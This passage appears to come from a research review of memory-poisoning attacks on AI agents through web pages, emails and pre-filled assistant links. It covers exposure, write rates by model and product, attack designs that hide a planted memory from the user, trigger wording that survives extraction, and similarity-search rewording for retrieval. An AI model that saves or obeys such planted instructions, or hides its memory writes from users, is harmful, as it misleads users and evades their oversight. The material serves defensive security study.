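Estimates of how much planted text is hidden depend on what researchers count. Khodayari and colleagues report that about 70% of the injections they found were in parts of a page that browsers never display. In Unit 42's data, plainly visible text was the most common method, at 37.8%. Much of the hidden text in the first study was in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of a page. Headers contained 7,887 of the 15,387 injections in the study's full collection, which also includes injections found through two search services for internet-connected machines. An agent that receives only the page's text never gets the headers, so it isn't exposed to these injections.

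Extraction may also make the text that survives it more effective. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models given plain text complied in up to 8% of trials. When the page's structure was preserved, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The trials measured compliance during the summary and did not test whether anything would enter a memory store.

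TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page in memory as a fact, then trusts it weeks later in unrelated tasks. The threat model describes how such an attack could unfold, not an attack that was observed.

An attacker doesn't have to hide text from a user who never looks at the page. Hiding is more useful against moderators and other visitors, since a listing with visible instructions to AI agents would put off human buyers.

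### Links that pre-fill the prompt

Many assistants accept links that contain a prompt, and clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, in which companies put these links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Some of the links also arrived by email. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

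This is a boundary case for the web-content attacker. The attacker still only publishes content, but the text arrives in q, the user's request, rather than in d, the outside content, so the model receives it as the user's own message. A defence that treats web pages as untrusted would therefore not apply, and a memory writer that saves only the user's words could save it too. Some of the prompts also send the assistant to the company's page, so the same click can deliver attacker-controlled text in both q and d.

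A pre-filled link works only if the user clicks it, and a careful user can hover over the button first and read the prompt in the address. Because that prompt reaches the model with the user's authority, the success rate of pre-filled links doesn't show how often text on a web page would be saved to memory.

Microsoft also says that many of the sites with these buttons have comment sections, and that an assistant that has learned to treat such a site as authoritative might extend that trust to a stranger's comment on it.

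### What the attacker does not control

| | Own page | Post on another site | Email or shared document | Pre-filled link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which user | Anyone whose search leads there | Anyone whose agent opens the post | The person addressed | Anyone who clicks |
| When | No control | No control | Time of sending only | No control |
| For what task | A guess from the page's topic | A guess from the site and the item | A guess from the recipient's work | The attacker writes the request |
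| How much text the model gets | No control | No control, and the site may shorten it first | No control | Normally the whole prompt |
| Whether the agent reads it at all | No control | No control | No control | Depends on the click |

A program may shorten a long page before passing it to the model, and the agent may stop reading once it has its answer. Two of the twelve live cases that Unit 42 describes had their instructions at the bottom of the page, where the model would miss them in either case. Timing matters most for posts on other people's sites, because a post has to survive moderation until a suitable user arrives. On an unpopular listing, that could take months.

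How much it matters that attackers can't control which agents read a web page depends on their aim. A seller who wants favourable reviews benefits when any user's agent reads the page. Someone who wants one company's invoices needs to reach that company's agent, and would do better with an email than a web page.

### How experiments supply the exposure

Most experiments on memory poisoning arrange for the agent to meet the payload. Pulipaka and colleagues do so by definition. In their set-up, d is material that the user has linked or attached, and the attacker's text is already in it. They built 700 test cases by pairing documents, such as news articles, legal filings and patents, with false memories to plant. The quantity that their attacker tries to maximise is

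E[ I_inj · I_ret · I_use ]

where each I is 1 if the step succeeds (writing, retrieval and use, in that order) and 0 if it fails, and E is the average over documents, planted memories and later requests. The formula has no term for exposure. A real attacker's chances would be lower by whatever fraction of intended victims never open the document.

Other work starts even later in the attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences. The article compares memory to a notebook into which someone has slipped a misleading instruction, and its account begins once that instruction is in place.

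Zou and colleagues fixed exposure in their main results, but they also ran a version in which the agents browsed freely. That version provides the only exposure rates in any of these studies. The agent came across the payload in 58.5% to 77.7% of runs, depending on the model and the attack text. The paper calls this percentage the poison rate.

These percentages are far higher than an attacker could expect without knowing what the agent will visit. Zou and colleagues first ran each task on clean pages and listed the items the agent saw, then used that list to match tasks and choose which page should carry the payload. Even so, the agent missed the payload in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of runs. The researchers explain that agents behave differently from run to run and that pages sometimes fail to load. Exposure is therefore uncertain even when a page is directly in the agent's path, and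 the experiment did not measure how often an attacker's page would be there.

Researchers have good reason to assume exposure in laboratory experiments, because they would need far more runs to learn anything about memory writing or retrieval if most runs ended before the agent encountered the payload. However, the resulting success rates are per exposure and don't measure how many exposures occur in ordinary use.

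### What would measure exposure

A rough calculation shows what is missing. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of their 1.2 billion Common Crawl addresses, which is about 8 per million. If an agent opened 1,000 of these addresses at random, its chance of meeting at least one injection would be

1 − (1 − 0.000008)^1000 ≈ 0.8%

Agents follow search results to a small, popular part of the web rather than opening pages at random, and that part could hold more or fewer injections than average. The count also includes header text that many agents never receive and injections of every kind, most of them unrelated to memory. The true figure for memory poisoning could differ from 0.8% by a large factor in either direction.

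Better evidence would come from records of what agents read. Companies that run browsing agents could search the pages their agents fetched for planted instructions and report the share of tasks affected. Researchers could put harmless, recognisable text on their own pages and count the agents that read it. Some site owners already do something similar. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections that act as traps, for example by telling an agent to contact an outside address. The owners' logs would show how often an agent read the text and obeyed it.

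Microsoft reports how many different prompts it found in pre-filled links, but not how many people clicked the links. Its account includes database queries that a company's security staff can use to list the employees who clicked a suspicious link. None of the other studies reports how often agents encountered planted text in ordinary use.

### Evidence from real use

Four organisations or research groups have looked for planted instructions outside the laboratory.

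| Source | Where it looked | What it found | Memory as a stated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days | 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries | Yes, in every case |
| Unit 42 | Web pages in its own monitoring data | 12 cases described in detail, including attempts to force payments and delete data | No |
| Google | Several editions of Common Crawl, November 2025 to February 2026 | Pranks, promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and a few attempts at theft or destruction | No |
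| Khodayari and colleagues | Common Crawl and two search services | 15,387 injections, over half of them meant to disrupt or degrade AI systems | No |

The three studies of web pages have no category for attempts to write to memory. This is weaker evidence of absence than it seems, because two of the studies, by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues, began with lists of known phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections try to override the model's task, which partly reflects the phrases they had searched for. The prompts Microsoft describes are polite requests to summarise a page and remember its publisher. A search for known phrases could easily miss the same request in the text of a page.

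One group of injections in Khodayari and colleagues' data also comes close to targeting memory. On a single site, 540 pages contain instructions for AI systems to treat the page as the authority on its topic and give it prominence in all discussions. An agent with a memory could save these instructions. Khodayari and colleagues class them as an attempt to manipulate reputation.

Microsoft's 50 prompts are attempts, and its account does not show that any customer's memory changed. It does include a demonstration with an invented website, in which the site appears among an assistant's saved memories after a click on the button, so the method worked on at least one assistant. Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. There is even less evidence that attacks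 through web pages have succeeded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one in the glasses advertisement worked on a deployed ad-checking system.

Microsoft considers the practice widespread. Every case it found involved a real business promoting itself, not hackers or scammers. However, a criminal would face no technical obstacle to copying the method, because free tools for making the links were already available, including a code package and a web page.

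Interest in planted instructions in general seems to be growing. Google measured a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, although it judged most of the attempts to be simple and many to be experiments or pranks. None of these four sources examined real users' memory stores, which would be necessary to learn whether planted instructions have changed what assistants remember.

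## How web content is written to memory and stays there

After an agent reads the attacker's page, the memory writer determines whether anything from the page outlasts the session. The write rate is the share of these exposures that leave the attacker's intended memory in the store. Measured write rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the kind of memory writer, the model that makes the decision, and whether that model receives the text as the user's words or as someone else's.

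### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues classify writes to long-term memory by what triggers them and what determines their content. They identify four channels, including compaction, in which a model condenses a long history into a shorter text.

| Channel | What sets off the write | What determines the content | What the author of a page has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember something | The command itself | Get the model to treat text on a page as a command |
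| Standing policy | Any incoming content, which the model checks against a rule in the system prompt, such as saving relevant information | The model's reading of the rule | Make the text look like something the rule covers, without having seen the rule |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | Have the text in the context at that moment and make it seem important |
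| Experience to procedure | A completed task, a new workflow or a recovery from an error | The agent's judgement that the steps are reusable | Get a harmful step into a task that finishes normally |

The attacker has some influence over when compaction happens. Web content takes up space in the context window, so a long enough page can trigger compaction while the payload is still there. The attacker can also repeat a claim in several wordings, because summarising models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance. A payload aimed at a standing policy doesn't need to contain a command. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that presents re-entering one's password at the attacker's address as normal procedure.

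One study tested six attacks on two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with 3,240 test cases in all. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts.

| Attack | Write rate, OpenClaw | Write rate, Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command to remember something | 18.3% | 42.7% |
| Command that takes effect when the user next agrees to something | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| Repeated claim aimed at compaction | 45.1% | 85.2% |
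| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 73.3% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | Channel absent | 58.3% |

Both columns use the same model, so the gap between them must come from the software around it. Hermes has a broader saving policy than OpenClaw and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. Hermes was nearly eight times as likely to save the false fact, so an attacker's chance of success can depend on a sentence or two in a system prompt that they may never have read.

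On OpenClaw, a command that waits for the user to agree to something worked much better than a plain command. This is likely because the memory write then seems to follow from the user's consent, even though the user agreed to something else.

These rates are only a rough guide to web pages. In the web-browsing cases, Dash and colleagues put the payload into the context as a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch a page. The label may have made the agent more cautious than it would be in practice, but the payload also always arrived complete.

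### Storing the raw record

A program that saves every session word for word doesn't fit any of the four channels, because no model decides what to keep. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included such a store for comparison, and all of its attack texts had a write rate of 100% there. The agents in the product-page attack by Zou and colleagues also save whole records. The hard parts of attacking such an agent are getting it to read the page and later to retrieve the record.

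An attacker may still struggle to keep a payload in memory if the agent uses a sliding window. If the window holds L tokens and an average session adds s tokens, the payload drops out after about L/s sessions, however persuasive it is. With a 32,000-token window and 4,000-token sessions, that would be about eight sessions.

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang and colleagues get around this by making the agent fetch a fresh copy of the payload from the attacker's page before it does anything else. They tested this on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, with three tasks that led the agent to the page followed by 20 unrelated ones. The payload stayed in the window throughout, whereas ordinary injection texts disappeared once the window filled up.

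The agent doesn't have to obey every time for this to work. Suppose that it makes the visit with probability p in each session, independently of the others, and that a copy lasts n sessions. The payload is lost only if n sessions in a row pass without a visit, which has probability

(1 − p)^n

For p = 0.5 and n = 8, this probability is about 0.4% for any given run of eight sessions, so an agent that ignores the instruction half the time could keep the payload for a long time.

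However, renewal requires the agent to have a browsing tool in every later session, and each visit leaves a trace in the agent's logs. If the page goes offline, the last copy leaves the window after n more sessions. An attacker who owns the website can keep the page up, but if the attacker is a seller on someone else's site, a moderator may delete the listing.

A vector store that never deletes anything doesn't have this problem, and copies of the payload accumulate in it. After 300 tasks that led the agent to the malicious page, Yang and colleagues counted about 240 copies of their payload in the store, against about 100 for ordinary injection texts. More copies should make the payload more likely to be retrieved, but few web-content attackers could count on the same agent reaching their page 300 times.

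### A memory tool that the agent calls

When the agent saves entries by calling a tool, the model that reads the attacker's page also chooses what to save from it. Pulipaka and colleagues provide the broadest measurements of this design. They use 700 test cases, each pairing a document with a false memory. In 500 of them the goal is to change what an assistant says, using false memories such as a brand preference, a political opinion or an invented debt. In the other 200 the goal is to change what an agent does with its tools, such as making it send finished files to an outside address. Half of the cases start with genuine memories already in the store. A write counts as successful only if a judge model classifies the saved entry as keeping the attacker's meaning.

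The researchers used a single payload template for all 700 pairs. To find it, they ran a search with GLM-4.7-Flash as the practice target, which produced 30 candidates. They narrowed these to ten by testing on Claude Haiku 4.5, then chose the final template by testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then measured write rates on six other models, with a memory tool and with an external manager, a separate program that does the saving.

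| Model | Behaviour goals, tool | Behaviour goals, external manager | Agent-action goals, tool | Agent-action goals, external manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

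Agent-action goals were harder to plant with the tool in every model. This may be partly because the search for the template used only behaviour goals. An attacker who wanted to steal files would run the search on agent-action goals and might do better. This difference in goals is unlikely to explain all of Claude's drop from 64.2% to 6.5%, since the other models lost between 2 and 22 percentage points. When an attack failed, Claude was more likely to refuse openly, while the other models more often ignored the text.

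A simpler attack placed the false memory in an invented user review at the end of the document, which is close to what someone could post on a shopping site. With the memory tool and behaviour goals, its write rate was below 5% on both GPT models and 0% on Claude, but 62.4% on Gemini, 62.8% on Kimi and 79.0% on DeepSeek. A fairly crude payload is therefore often enough against some models, while others require a carefully refined one.

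Only 72 of the 700 documents were raw web pages, and most of those came from Wikipedia. The user had supplied every document for the assistant to work with. An agent that finds a page through search might give its contents less weight.

### Swapping the set-ups

Besides using different models, the companies' products differ in how they present a document to the model, how their memory tools work, and where they mark the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated these set-ups where they could, then ran models in the imitated set-ups of other companies.

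GPT-5.5 saved nearly every planted memory in a GPT-style set-up but fewer in Claude-style and Gemini-style ones. Claude still resisted agent-action goals comparatively well in more permissive set-ups. The researchers take this as a sign that its safety training contributes to this resistance.

The write rate therefore depends on the whole product. An attacker who knows only which model the victim uses can't infer the rate, and should learn more by practising on the actual product than on the bare model. Readers of the table above can't assume that all its rates hold for the real products either, because some of the imitated set-ups use leaked or reconstructed prompts that may differ from those in use.

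### Checks on live products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22. Claude's rate of 96% is far above the 64.2% and 6.5% measured in the benchmark.

Most of this difference probably arises because the researchers chose cases from attacks that had already succeeded. The live result therefore measures how often a successful attack works again on the real website, not how often attacks succeed in the first place. With only 25 trials, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% upwards.

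With the memory tool, Claude saved the planted memory in 321 of the 500 behaviour cases and 13 of the 200 agent-action cases, or 334 of 700 (48%). If 96% of those successes carried over to the live website and none of the failures became successes, the success rate there for all 700 cases would be roughly 46%.

The real figure could be higher, because some attacks that failed in the benchmark might work on the website if the live product is more permissive than the researchers' imitation of it. Finding out would require testing those attacks on the live product. The checks do show that planted memories can get into the products people use, which the imitation alone could not establish.

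### One email and no second chance

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) studies an attacker who sends a single email and never learns what the agent did with it. Its main targets are personal agents such as OpenClaw, which keep their memories in text files and save new ones with ordinary file edits.

Their attack, MemGhost, is a language model trained to write such emails. In training, a practice agent reads each draft, and a judge model scores the draft on whether the false memory got into the agent's files and whether the agent's reply revealed the attack. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on high-scoring drafts. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards drafts that score well, while varying the practice agent's model, instructions or task. The trained model writes an email for a new false memory in one attempt.

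They tested it on 56 false memories that it had not seen in training. An agent could come across the email during a scheduled inbox check or when the user asked about new messages.

| Model | Write rate, scheduled check | Write rate, user's request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 98.2% |
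| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 96.4% |

Five types of handwritten attack text never got GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to save a memory. An automatic search that refined each email separately against the practice agent reached success rates of 40% and 35% on GPT-5.4 but still 0% on Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who tested only those methods would have concluded that Sonnet 4.6 was immune.

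The payloads also worked on agents that the practice agent was not built to imitate. On NanoClaw, for example, the write rate with GPT-5.4 was 87.5% in scheduled checks and 92.9% on request. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the text files with Mem0, the fact-extracting memory system. They counted the complete attack as successful only if the memory was saved, stayed hidden from the user and later had its effect. In scheduled checks, it still succeeded in 85.7% of cases on both OpenClaw and Hermes.

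Email probably suits this attack better than a web page does. People often want an assistant to save facts, appointments and requests from their mail. A product page or troubleshooting guide gives the agent less reason to record anything about its user. Zhang and colleagues expect their results to extend to other kinds of outside content but tested only email. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), which reports attacks on five memory agents through emails and calendar invitations, also leaves web content for later work.

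### A separate manager that extracts facts

In the sleeper study, write rates were lower for all six models when an external manager did the saving. The manager saves a claim from a document only if the claim passes for a fact about the user, and claims from the invented-review attack almost never did. On DeepSeek, the attack's write rate for behaviour goals fell from 79.0% with the tool to 5.4% with the manager.

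Wang and colleagues looked more closely at what extraction does to a payload. Their attacker wants to plant a backdoor, a false statement that a trigger phrase activates, as in AgentPoison. Both parts must get into the store together, and extraction can prevent this in several ways:

- It may drop the trigger as irrelevant.
- It may store the trigger and the false statement as separate entries, so that retrieving one doesn't bring up the other.
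- It may reword the trigger, so that the stored version no longer matches the one in the later request.

The MemPoison attack uses a sentence in which the trigger and the statement depend on each other, which makes it harder for the extractor to keep one without the other. The trigger also resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually copy names exactly when they rewrite a text. Triggers longer than three tokens did worse because the extractor paraphrased or shortened them more often.

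The table gives write rates for a personal assistant with three memory systems. For every text except the first, a write counts only if both the trigger and the false statement survive.

| Text | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement without a trigger | 87% | 93% | 97% |
| False statement with the trigger simply attached | 18% | 59% | 50% |
| AgentPoison, adapted to conversation | 87% | 63% | 57% |
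| MINJA | 72% | 27% | 17% |
| MemPoison | 100% | 91% | 98% |

The first row matters most for a web-content attacker because such an attacker usually can't put a trigger into the victim's later requests. These systems saved a plain false statement nearly every time, with a rate of 99% to 100% on a medical and a financial agent. Extraction removed odd phrases and long chains of reasoning, but it did not check whether a statement was true.

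However, Wang and colleagues delivered all these texts through chat, as the user's own words, and an extractor is designed to save what users say about themselves. They also describe delivering texts through web pages and shared documents, but did not test this.

Wang and colleagues' results for Claude seem at first to contradict the sleeper study. Claude Opus 4.6 had a write rate of 92% when a separate memory system did the saving, but only 20% in Hermes, where Claude itself decided what to store. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training helps more when a model chooses what to remember than when it answers from memories already stored. In the sleeper study, Pulipaka and colleagues found the reverse for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a rate of 64.2% when the model saved memories through a tool and 13.6% when an external manager saved them.

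The models and payloads differ, but how the text arrived may explain much of this. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it appeared to come from the user, so its source gave an extractor no grounds for rejecting it, though Claude could still object to its content. In the sleeper study, the text came in a document, so a manager looking for facts about the user could reasonably skip it.

If this explanation is right, a separate manager helps only when it can distinguish the user's words from someone else's. It would give little protection against the pre-filled links that Microsoft described, because these links deliver the attacker's text as the user's message.

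### Summaries, lessons and procedures

Some agents store a summary of each session, or lessons drawn from it, instead of the record itself. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang and colleagues tested the same attack on three kinds of memory. When the agent stored the raw history, it carried out the malicious command in about 77% of later tasks. The rate fell to about 12% when it stored a written reflection on the session, and to between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons from experience.

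These figures also depend on what the agent did later, so they don't measure how often the payload was written to memory. A summary might keep a weakened version of the payload that the agent then ignores. Yang and colleagues say the rewriting sometimes removes long injection texts as noise, but they don't accept it as a defence because an instruction that survives can become a permanent rule for the agent. That seems fair when many agents read the attacker's page, but for a single user a fall from 77% to 12% is a large reduction in risk.

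The low figures may also reflect a mismatch between payload and writer, since Yang and colleagues designed no version of their payload for summarising. Dash and colleagues did design an attack for compaction, and it had write rates of 45.1% and 85.2%. The two studies measure different things on different agents, so the gap doesn't show how much a better design helps. An attacker who expects a summary can still write for one, for example by using short factual claims instead of long instructions.

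Unit 42 demonstrated this route in 2025 on an agent built with Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's commercial service for running AI models. A malicious web page alone was enough to get instructions into the agent's memory through the session summary. A single demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in writing to memory.

Planted entries can also survive when the memory system later consolidates its contents. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor, ran between 10 and 40 rounds of harmless conversation and let the system consolidate its entries. The attack's success rate fell only from 96% after 10 rounds to 92% after 40, while the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% to 81%. Repeated summarising blurred genuine memories or added details that no one had supplied, but it did less damage to the planted entry, which was a compact sentence built around a name.

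Procedures may even become more firmly established with use. Hermes can turn a completed task into a saved skill, a set of steps for similar tasks. Dash and colleagues point out that Hermes treats every run without an error as confirmation that the steps are right. Later revisions build on the existing version, including any step the attacker added. They describe this as a design weakness but did not follow a poisoned skill through many revisions.

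### What the attacker can influence but not dictate

Models usually rephrase what they save, so an attacker who gets content into memory usually cannot control its exact wording. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore counted a write as successful if the entry kept the intended meaning. That is often enough for a false preference, but a small change to a web address or account number would ruin the attack.

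The attacker also can't choose which memory file the entry goes in, because the agent decides that. OpenClaw loads some memory files at the start of every session and searches others only when needed, so an entry in a file that is always loaded is far more useful to the attacker. In training, Zhang and colleagues scored a write to one of these files five times as high as a similar write to a file that depends on retrieval, which pushes payloads towards the files that are always loaded.

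The attacker also can't be sure that the user won't notice. When the user asked about new mail, GPT-5.4's replies concealed the attack in 82.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 51.8%. MiniMax-M2.5's did so in only 21.4%, because it tends to print its reasoning. When the user instead asked what the agent had checked and done, GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw concealed the attack in just 7.1% of cases, and the write rate fell from 94.6% to 67.9%. A user who learns of the entry can delete it if the product allows that.

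The developer has more control than either of them, and can change the saving policy, raise the compaction threshold or tell the model to save nothing from outside content. The effects of these changes vary between models. Any of them can suddenly stop a well-tested payload from working, and the attacker may not know why.

An attacker can't correct a memory that was saved in the wrong form, either, except by getting the agent to read something again. The renewal attack in *Zombie Agents* is unusual because the agent keeps returning to a page the attacker controls, so the attacker can change the text there and have the new version enter memory on the next visit.

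## When a poisoned entry is retrieved by similarity

A poisoned memory entry has no effect until the retriever places it in the context of a later session. With top-k selection, whether the entry is retrieved depends on what the user asks and on every other entry in the store, and a web-content attacker can see neither.

### Beating the k-th best entry

Under the top-k condition given earlier, a poisoned entry enters the context for a request q if its similarity to q exceeds s_k(q), the k-th best score among the other entries. It doesn't have to be the best match, and even a poor match is retrieved if s_k(q) is low enough.

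Suppose the retriever returns three entries (k = 3) and the user asks which running shoes to buy. The best genuine entries, all about the user's exercise habits, score 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55. The attacker's entry, which falsely says that the user trusts a certain shoe brand, scores 0.57, so it enters the context in place of the entry at 0.55. The next day, the user asks for help with a tax form. The poisoned entry is still in the store, but it now scores 0.21 and isn't retrieved, because several genuine entries about the user's job and finances score above 0.40.

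Suppose the store had contained one more note about running, with a score of 0.60 for the shoe request. The three best genuine scores would have been 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, and the poisoned entry, at 0.57, would not have been retrieved. Adding a genuine entry can raise s_k(q) but never lower it.

In a rough model, each genuine entry has a 1% chance of outscoring the poisoned one for a given request, independently of the others. With k = 3, the agent retrieves the poisoned entry if at most two genuine entries outscore it.

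| Genuine entries in the store | Expected number that beat the poisoned entry | Chance that the poisoned entry gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 92% |
| 300 | 3 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3% |

The 1% is only an illustration, and real entries cluster by topic. A thousand notes about cooking would do little to keep a false note about shoes from being retrieved. The false note's chance of retrieval depends on how many genuine entries concern the topic the attacker has chosen.

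This makes it hard for the attacker to choose a topic. A memory about a subject the user often raises has many chances to be relevant, but the store probably already holds many genuine entries on that subject. A programmer's assistant might have dozens of notes on coding habits, and a false one would have to outscore most of them. A false note about the user's favourite brand of printer ink would have almost no competition, but a year might pass before the user makes a relevant request.

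### Why one entry cannot match every request

Ideally, from the attacker's point of view, the retriever would return the poisoned entry whatever the user asked. There is a geometric limit on how close a single entry can get to this. Scale all embeddings to length 1, so that the cosine of two vectors is simply their dot product. For n requests with embeddings q₁ to qₙ, the mean similarity of the entry m to the requests is

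(m · q₁ + … + m · qₙ) / n = m · q̄

where q̄ is the average of the request vectors. The dot product of a unit vector with any other vector is at most the other vector's length, so the mean similarity cannot exceed ‖q̄‖. An entry reaches this limit when it points in the same direction as q̄, which makes it a compromise between all the requests.

If the requests have nothing in common, their vectors are mutually orthogonal, meaning that every pair has a similarity of 0. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of n such unit vectors has length √n. Dividing by n gives the length of the average:

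‖q̄‖ = √n / n = 1/√n

The highest possible mean similarity is therefore 0.5 for four unrelated requests and 0.2 for twenty-five. In the example above, a score of about 0.2 was far too low.

An attacker could give up on some requests to score better on others, but this has a limit too. If the requests are mutually orthogonal, the squares of the entry's similarities to them add up to at most 1, so the entry can score t or more on at most 1/t² of them. For a score of 0.57, the maximum is three, so the false note about shoes could have reached it on the shoe request and at most two others, if all three were unrelated to one another.

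### Where real embeddings differ

Real requests are rarely orthogonal. Many share a language, a tone or a sentence pattern, and embedding models tend to crowd texts into part of the space instead of spreading them evenly in all directions. If the average similarity between two different requests is c, the limit on the mean becomes

‖q̄‖ = √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) · c)

For c = 0.3 and twenty-five requests, the limit is 0.57 instead of 0.2. As the number of requests grows, it approaches √c, about 0.55 here, instead of falling towards zero.

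The crowded space raises the poisoned entry's similarity scores, but it also raises those of genuine entries, which limits the attacker's advantage. If the agent retrieves only the top three entries, it usually won't retrieve a poisoned entry that scores 0.57 on every request when three genuine entries usually score 0.60. Predicting whether a poisoned entry will be retrieved therefore requires the competing entries' scores as well as its own.

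Attackers can gain more from hubs, which are points in high-dimensional data that are among the nearest neighbours of an unusually large number of others. A vague note, or one that touches on several subjects, might be a hub in a memory store. An attacker with the embedding model's weights can search for such texts directly, while one without them can test candidates on a public model and hope that the victim's model behaves similarly.

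AgentPoison's optimised triggers also exploit the uneven embedding space, but by changing the user's request. In Gowda's test of that attack, the similarity between the request and the planted entry was about 0.78 with the trigger and 0.45 without it. The author of a web page can't add a trigger to the request, so any gain in similarity must come from the wording of the entry.

### Corpus poisoning

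Before agents had memories, attacks on similarity search targeted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model consults a collection of documents before answering. In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds documents to that collection. In a well-known example, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the attacker chooses a question in advance and plants texts that lead the model to a particular wrong answer. Gowda cites success rates above 90% for this attack on collections of a million documents.

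A larger store is generally harder to attack, but size helps less against *PoisonedRAG* because the attacker knows the question. One version of the attack uses the embedding model's gradients to swap words until the planted text scores highly for that question, which requires the model's weights. Another version needs no weights and begins the planted text with the question itself. Few genuine documents resemble a question as closely as a copy of it does, so even among a million of them, few may outrank the planted text.

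Both versions assume that the planted text enters the collection unchanged. Pulipaka and colleagues left *PoisonedRAG* out of their comparison of attacks because it needs direct access to the collection, which their attacker lacks. An attacker who controls only web content has to guess the later request, and the memory writer may rephrase or discard the planted text. Success rates for corpus poisoning show how well retrieval can work when the attacker knows the question and controls the wording, so they are a poor guide to attacks through memory.

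### Guessing requests and rewording the memory

Pulipaka and colleagues adapted the idea for an attacker who has to guess the user's requests. For each false memory, they assembled requests that a user might plausibly make on the same subject. A language model then proposed rewordings of the memory, 20 at a time for five rounds. In each round, the researchers gave the model recent candidates with their scores, along with lists of which requests the best version so far matched well or badly. A second model rejected rewordings that changed the meaning. The search kept the remaining version with the highest average similarity to the guessed requests, or the original memory if no rewording passed.

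The search maximises m · q̄, the same quantity as in the limit above, so it moves the memory towards the centre of the guessed requests. It works best when those requests cover a narrow subject. For example, twenty-five requests about refunds for computer games might have an average pairwise similarity of 0.6, which puts the limit at 0.78. If the attacker adds requests about flights, recipes and tax, the limit drops, and the best compromise moves further from each subject.

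The resulting texts are longer and less tidy than the originals. Many add near-synonyms, so a short complaint about a shop's refund policy also mentions refund requests and consumer rules. Some describe a whole workflow where the original named one step. Others are phrased like a person asking for help, because real requests often are.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's embedding model for this search. Pulipaka and colleagues scored the rewordings with an OpenAI model and ran their embedding-based retrieval tests with one from the Qwen family. A stand-in model should be good enough whenever it and the victim's model place roughly the same texts close together.

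However, the memory writer may reduce a carefully padded sentence to its central claim. This might barely affect retrieval if the paraphrase stays on the same subject. Gowda found that replacing words in planted entries with synonyms left their retrieval rate almost unchanged. A summary that drops half of the added terms might lower the rate more than synonyms do, because the memory would lose the words that linked it to some of the requests the attacker guessed.

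An attacker can also plant several variants, each aimed at a different group of requests. If twenty-five unrelated requests are split evenly among five entries, each entry's mean similarity to its own group can be at most 1/√5, or about 0.45, compared with 0.2 for a single entry covering all of them. But the memory writer has to accept each variant separately. A system such as Mem0, which compares every new fact with similar stored ones, might merge the variants. A page with five versions of the same claim may also look more suspicious to the model than a page with one.

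### When the stored entry is a whole task

Rewording matters less when the agent stores raw records, because the attacker's text may be only a small part of the entry. In the product-page attack, the entry is the record of a complete shopping task. If the system embeds the whole record as one unit, or embeds only the original request, the seller's wording has little effect on the similarity score. If the system splits the record into chunks, the payload's wording matters more, but the chunk containing it has to match the later request on its own.

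The seller still has one advantage because the user came to the page for a reason. Someone who shops for controller skins is more likely than most people to ask about games later, so by choosing what to sell, the seller has already made a reasonable guess about future requests. A general page about the weather would provide much less basis for such a guess.

Zou and colleagues tested about 280 pairs of tasks linked in this way, such as one involving electronics and one about posting technology reviews. They say that the attacker can make retrieval likely but cannot guarantee it. Because they chose related pairs, the second task in every test suits the attack. In real use, most later tasks would probably be about something else, though the same poisoned record could come up in several of them, which partly makes up for this.

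### Retrieval rates in the sleeper study

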